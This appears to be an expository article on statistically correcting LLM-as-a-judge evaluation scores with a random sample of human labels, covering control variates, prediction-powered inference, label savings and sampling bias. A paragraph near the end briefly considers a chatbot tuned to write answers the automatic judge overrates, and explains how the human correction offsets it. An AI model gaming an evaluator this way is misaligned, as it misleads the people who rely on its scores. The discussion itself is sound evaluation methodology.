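Suppose a chatbot has answered 10,000 questions, and a model judge accepts 60% of the answers. People then check a random sample of 200. They accept 52% of the sample, while the judge accepts 62% of it. On these answers the judge is 10 points too generous, so we subtract 10 points from its overall figure and estimate that people would accept 50% of all the answers. In general,

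estimate = mean automatic score over all outputs + mean of (human score − automatic score) over the sample

which here is 60% + (52% − 62%) = 50%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many random samples, whatever mistakes the automatic judge makes. The average difference between human and automatic scores varies from sample to sample, but its expected value is the difference over all outputs, and adding that difference to the automatic average gives the human average. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size.

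Without the judge, the estimate would have been 52%. The judge's scores lower it because they suggest that the sample was slightly better than the rest of the answers (62% compared with 60%). The judge contributes only this comparison, so it can be useful even when its own average is badly wrong.

Each model needs its own human sample, because an automatic judge may score one model too high and another too low. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each model disagrees with the key only on its extra correct answers, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%. A human sample for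 each model would show, on average, that the judge scored A 10 points too high and B 10 points too low.

### How much the judge adds

How much human work this saves depends on how often the judge is right. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are good and the judge is right about 85% of them, with as many false acceptances as false rejections. With 200 human labels and no judge, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate) is

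√(0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

where 0.25 is the variance of a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With the judge, the difference between the human and automatic scores is 0 for 85% of answers, +1 for 7.5% and −1 for 7.5%, which gives a variance of 0.15. The standard error falls to

√(0.15 ÷ 200 + 0.25 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.028

Without the judge, people would have to label about 320 answers to do as well. The formula treats the 200 answers as separate from the 10,000, but the sample is so small that the overlap hardly matters. A million automatic scores would raise the 320 only to about 330, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 200 labels.

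One-sided errors by the judge do not harm the corrected estimate. If all the errors were false acceptances, the judge's own average would be 15 points too high, but the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 0.026, slightly lower than with balanced errors.

A weighted version does somewhat better:

estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (automatic mean over all outputs − automatic mean on the sample)

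Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge's scores. The best value depends on how closely those scores follow the human ones. In the example it is about 0.69, which lowers the standard error to 0.0255, making the estimate as precise as one from about 385 human labels alone, though it uses only 200. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to estimate λ from the data so that the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone.

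The weight matters most when the judge is inaccurate. The table shows how many human labels the 200 are equivalent to with judges of different accuracy, assuming half the answers are good and errors are balanced.

| Judge's accuracy | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 164 | 237 |
| 85% | 323 | 385 |
| 95% | 909 | 971 |

When the automatic judge is right 70% of the time, the plain correction adds more noise than it removes, so researchers would do better to use the human judgements alone. The weighted correction still gives a slightly better estimate than the human judgements alone.

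### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this use of an automatic score a control variate. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, brought the technique to language evaluation. They collected 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and of answers from question-answering systems, and found that metrics such as ROUGE would have reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

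One reason was that the metrics were poor at recognising good answers. Of the distinct answers to the questions, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. The other reason was inconsistency among the judges. Chaganty and colleagues show that each human label becomes more valuable by a factor of

(1 + γ) ÷ (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average human judgement, and γ is the variance due to the judges' inconsistency divided by the variance in actual quality. When workers rated the overall quality of summaries, γ was about 1. Even a perfect metric, with ρ = 1, could then only have doubled the value of a label.

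The team also had workers correct each summary and measured how much they changed. This lowered γ to 0.36, so a perfect metric could have cut the number of labels needed by a factor of nearly four. But a correction cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15, so needing fewer labels would not necessarily have saved money. Chaganty and colleagues also point out that changing the task changes what the evaluation measures. They prove that no unbiased method using the same scores has a lower worst-case variance than theirs, so larger savings have to come from better metrics or more consistent judges.

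*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its current name, extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients, and showed how to calculate confidence intervals that are valid for any predictive model. In the example with 200 labels, the 95% interval shrinks from ±6.9 points to ±5.5, or ±5.0 with the best weight. Survey statisticians already knew the formula for averages, which they use to combine a small survey with information about the whole population.

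The guarantee has two conditions that are easy to break. The labelled outputs must come from the same population as the rest, and, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, the predictions must not depend on the data used for the correction. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 200 labels breaks the second condition. The judge will probably look more accurate on those labels than elsewhere, so the correction may be too small. The researcher should use one set of labels to choose the prompt and another to estimate the correction.

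Language models have made better control variates than ROUGE, though not by much. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) estimated how often people prefer one chatbot to another. If automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's. Off-the-shelf models saved up to 12.2% of the labels, and a model trained further on people's votes about other chatbots saved up to 24.8%.

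*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) ranked 20 chatbots using 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Combining a small set of human votes with GPT-4o mini's judgements was as precise as using 20% to 25% more human votes alone, so the same precision required 17% to 20% fewer human votes. If the same gain applied to a 53% win rate, detecting it would take about 1,800 human comparisons instead of 2,180.

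These savings are modest because automatic judges often disagree with individual voters. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If the chatbots are evenly matched and the errors are balanced, that rate implies a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of 13%. A better judge might not save much more. If voters split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a judge that always picks the more popular answer would save only 16%.

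### Why a judge rarely does better than double the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any unbiased correction based on a random sample of labels. They consider outputs that are either right or wrong, and assume that

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true labels ≤ model's true score

The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels is then at most 0.5, so the judge can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many automatic scores it provides.

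High agreement between an automatic judge and human labels does not guarantee that fewer labels are needed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading the answers. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Only half its rejections are then correct, its squared correlation with the labels is 0.44, and 200 labels combined with its verdicts give at most the precision of 360 labels alone. If the judge instead accepts every answer, it agrees with the labels just as often but does not reduce the number needed.

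The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gains were below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU they were often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the gains somewhat, and the gain slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge.

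The assumption about agreement is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. It may fail when the judge has a reference answer or a good rubric, because judging is then easier than producing an answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Answer matching could raise it further on questions where its mistakes are very rare.

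The assumption also fails for two evenly matched chatbots, because each has a true win rate of 50% and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. But the judge would need to agree with about 85% of human votes to double the value of those votes, and GPT-5.2 agrees with only 68%.

The proof also assumes that researchers sample all questions the same way. They might gain more by dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each, but in the team's tests on strong models, adding a judge to such a scheme rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. If the crowdworkers make more mistakes than the system they are judging, their labels can't replace more than half of the experts' work.

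### Ranking metrics by the work they save

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply the method to machine translation and use it to compare metrics. For each pair of translation systems, they calculate the difference between the two systems' scores on each passage, once using human scores and once using the metric's. The squared correlation between the two sets of differences is the share of human work that the metric would save. The average of this share over all pairs is the metric's saving ratio, so a metric with a ratio of 0.4 would let people judge about 40% fewer passages. Even a metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can save work, because the weight λ can be negative.

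The team tested the method on six WMT datasets in which every passage had a human score, so they knew the true difference between systems. They repeatedly drew between 20 and 200 passages with human scores and 800 with only automatic ones. When they used only scores from GEMBA, the prompted language model, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than MetricX did.

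The resulting ranking of metrics was closer to rankings based on individual passages than to those based on whole systems. This makes sense because the human sample already corrects the metric's average, so the metric adds information only if it predicts which passages one system translates better than the other. A metric that ranks systems well may therefore be a poor choice for this purpose.

Gao and colleagues also found that people should judge both systems on the same passages. Using different passages for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset. In simulations with few human labels, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives. A test based on random shuffling was more reliable, but less likely to detect real differences.

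### Choosing what people judge

Researchers will learn little from many of the outputs in a random sample. If two systems translate a passage in nearly the same words, judging both translations won't help much in separating the systems. Lavie and colleagues explain that WMT therefore kept only the most diversely translated half of the passages for human judging in 2025. Every system was judged on the same passages, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but the scores reflect performance on an unusually difficult set of texts. The selection can also miss important errors, because chrF, the metric used to make it, rates translations that differ only by the word "not" as almost identical.

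When researchers use human scores to correct automatic ones, the choice of which items people score can also bias the result. Suppose half of 10,000 passages are hard and half are easy, and an automatic judge overrates translations by 10 points on the hard ones and 2 points on the easy ones. Its average error is 6 points. If people score only hard passages, the correction subtracts 10 points from everything, and the estimated average is 4 points too low. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals may be wrong when the labelled items are not a uniformly random sample, and they offer versions of their method that adjust for some differences between the labelled items and the rest.

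Researchers can still concentrate on the hard passages if they know how likely each passage was to be chosen. From a collection split evenly between hard and easy passages, they might have people judge 150 randomly chosen hard ones and 50 randomly chosen easy ones. A simple average of the automatic judge's errors would be 8 points, but weighting the two halves equally gives the correct 6. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) describes a more general method, active testing, which selects the most useful items for labelling while keeping the estimate unbiased. Weighting cannot correct for passages that had no chance of being chosen, such as the half that WMT left out.

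Having people check only the answers the judge is unsure about carries the same risk, because nobody would see its confident mistakes. Letting the judge skip difficult answers is no safer. Dorner and colleagues point out that this can bias a comparison if the judge skips more of one model's good or bad answers than another's.

Most versions of the method assume that earlier votes don't influence which items people judge next. Choosing items as the results come in breaks this assumption, so it needs different statistics. WMT planned to choose items this way in 2026, by judging less of the weaker systems' output. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for ranking language models that allows earlier votes to influence which items are judged next.

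### What the correction leaves unchanged

The method corrects an average, not the scores of individual answers. Knowing that the automatic judge scores answers 10 points too high on average doesn't help a user decide whether one piece of medical advice is safe. The sample may also miss rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none.

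Within those limits, the correction offers some protection against systems tuned to the judge. If a developer has trained a chatbot to write answers that the judge overrates, a fresh sample of its answers labelled by people will show a larger average error, and the correction will grow to match. This works only if those people don't overrate the same answers.

The corrected figure estimates what those people would have said if they had judged everything. If they overlook factual errors in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, the estimate will have the same bias, and a narrower confidence interval will make it look more trustworthy than it is. The choice of people can also matter more than the choice of automatic judge. On SummEval, experts and crowdworkers hardly agreed, so correcting the same automatic judge to match each group could produce two different but statistically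 valid rankings of the systems.
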